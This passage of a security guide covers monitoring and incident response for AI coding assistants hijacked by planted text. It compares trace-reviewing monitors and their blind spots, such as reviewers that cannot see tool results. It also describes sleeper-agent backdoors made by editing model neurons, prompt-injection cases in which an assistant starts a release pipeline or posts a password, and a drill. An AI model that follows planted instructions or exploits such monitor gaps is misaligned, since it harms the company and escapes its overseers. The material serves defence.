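New tools can cause many false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that one detector recognised, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names during training largely fixed this. A company that adds an MCP server should check its detector's alarm rate the same day.

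### Having a model review the trace

A language model can read a session's trace and check whether each call served the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions for this. The reviewing model receives the user's request and the assistant's calls but not the tool results, so planted text can reach it only if the assistant has copied that text into a call's arguments. Without those results, the reviewer also can't detect that a comment repeats a restricted page.

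The table shows what their results imply for 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked.

| Reviewing model | Recordings | Hijacked sessions flagged, of 20 | Clean sessions flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 18 | 170 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 17 | 217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 18 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 17 | 307 |

Unlike the trained detectors, AlignmentCheck worked on both sets of recordings. But Sonnet 5.5 raised about eight times as many false alarms on AgentDrift, perhaps partly because that set includes harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. Even the false-positive rate in the best row would be hard to manage, because it would produce about 380 false alarms a day across the 10,000 daily tasks that the 500 engineers give their assistants.

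Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, used fixed rules to choose which calls a model should review. Some rules cover single calls, and others cover sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The model examines each selected call and the trace leading up to it before the call runs. The researchers tested this by replaying 149 recorded runs.

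| What the model reviewed | Harmful runs detected, of 81 | Safe runs flagged, of 68 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 66 | 8 | 47,800 |
| Calls chosen by the original rules | 30 | 9 | 34,000 |
| Calls chosen by the tuned rules | 59 | 4 | 14,600 |

The researchers tuned the system by having Claude Sonnet 5.5, also the reviewing model, study earlier failures and rewrite the rules and the reviewer's instructions. Tuning clearly helped, but the drop in false alarms could be due to chance. In an earlier check, the tuned version flagged 8 of 33 safe runs. The harm in these recordings came from malicious requests and careless mistakes, so the results may not apply to prompt injection.

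In five of the harmful runs that only the full review caught, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of these were browser clicks that the recording identified by number instead of by the button's label. A company whose assistant operates a design program through its graphical interface should log the labels of the buttons it clicks.

Anthropic's safeguards refused some of the review requests, mostly those about malicious traces. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm, which is a sensible default because the worst sessions could otherwise go unreviewed. The system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* likewise keeps its warning if the reviewing model returns an error.

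All these measurements come from benchmarks or simulations, and comparable figures from a company's own engineering logs are lacking. For now, it makes sense to use fixed rules to hold the few calls that can do serious damage, and a model to sort the remaining alarms. Learned baselines are better suited to threat hunting, where a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check and doesn't interrupt an engineer.

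### One alarm, several possible causes

If the alarm for the Payments pipeline goes off, planted text may be the cause. The developer may also have asked for the release earlier in the session and forgotten, or the model may have selected the wrong pipeline because two have similar names.

Someone may also have stolen the developer's credentials. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package stole Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions credentials when Python started. A thief could use those credentials to run the pipeline without using an AI assistant.

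The model itself could be poisoned. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until triggered. This took changes to fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. Leading AI agents found the altered weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned training data or a poisoned copy of a model can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. A company can inspect the weights of a model it downloads and runs, but has to rely on the supplier if it uses a hosted one.

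Investigators should first find out which of the assistant's calls ran, what they changed, and who could see the results. An unwanted production release needs to be stopped regardless of its cause, which may take days to work out.

The permanent fix still depends on the cause, since deleting a planted comment won't repair a poisoned model. To find the cause, the team can rerun the task in an isolated copy without the suspicious text. If the unwanted call happens again, the text probably wasn't the cause. If it doesn't, the text probably was, although a poisoned model might have been reacting to a trigger in the text.

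### What to do after an alarm

1. Pause the session without deleting it, and stop anything it started. A release pipeline will keep running after the assistant stops. The platform in *BekchiAI* has a remote kill switch, but it works only when the agent's software next checks for commands, and it won't stop malicious code running outside that software.

2. Revoke the assistant's credentials at the service that issued them. The NSA points out that MCP doesn't specify how to revoke a token. The team must also replace any secrets the assistant read, because revoking Novak's token doesn't change the password on the wiki page. If malware may have stolen the credentials, someone should create the new ones on a clean machine.

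3. Preserve the trace by copying the event records, and the stored text they refer to, before any scheduled deletion removes them.

4. Quarantine the planted record, so that no assistant can read it but investigators can. If it is a customer's bug report, the bug may be real, and engineers will need a clean copy. The named author may be a victim too, since someone could have taken over their account.

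5. Find every other session that read the record. The team should search for the text's hash as well as the ticket number, because the attacker may have planted copies, and then check the same author's other contributions. It should also look for sessions that read anything the affected assistant wrote, such as comments, tickets or saved notes, which may have carried the instruction further. Microsoft recommends saved queries for common investigations, such as listing every tool an agent used in the past 24 hours. It is much easier to write these before an incident.

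6. Reverse the changes. For code, this means withdrawing the approval, reverting any merge, and rebuilding and redeploying from a version that predates the attack. For the bolt, someone has to restore the torque of 50 N·m through normal change control, then find every drawing, work instruction and order that copied 70. Some effects are permanent. Deleting Novak's comment doesn't make the password secret again, and the code host may already have emailed the comment to everyone following the pull request.

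7. Add the case to the company's private tests. The new test should check that the policy check stops the call and that the alarm fires. If the company trains models on recorded sessions, it should remove the affected ones, because they could teach a new model to repeat the attack.

The order of these steps can change. If a release is installing a faulty update on customers' machines, someone should roll it back before searching for other sessions. A single misread request may need only the pause and the reversal.

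### A harmless drill

Underhill recommends incident response testing alongside activity monitoring. A simple drill can show whether an alarm reaches a person and how long it takes.

For the drill, the team creates two dummy projects, a pipeline that only writes a line to a file, and a fake password. A test script then sends the same kinds of tool calls as the Azure DevOps attack through the normal client, gateway and server. It reads a pull request in one project that is labelled as coming from outside, starts the pipeline in the other, and posts the fake password in a comment. The drill doesn't depend on fooling a model with planted instructions. One manager knows about it, but the people on call don't.

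The policy check should hold the pipeline run and the comment. If it does, the team can briefly exempt the dummy projects from the check and send the calls again to test the alarms. The times below are invented but based on Splunk's default schedule.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The comment appears | 14:03 |
| Its record reaches the SIEM | 14:04 |
| The hourly rule runs and raises an alarm | 15:00 |
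| An analyst opens the alarm | 15:20 |
| The analyst pauses the session | 15:31 |

The response took 88 minutes, including a 56-minute wait for the rule to run on the record. Another analyst would not have shortened that wait. If no alarm arrives, the team can trace the record through each system to find where it stopped. The rule may still be switched off, or it may be one of Splunk's hunting rules, which never alert anyone.

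Splunk also provides recorded attack logs that a company can replay to check a rule quickly after editing it. A replay doesn't show whether records from developers' laptops reach the SIEM. The team should repeat the full drill after any change to the log format, and at least once on a Friday evening.
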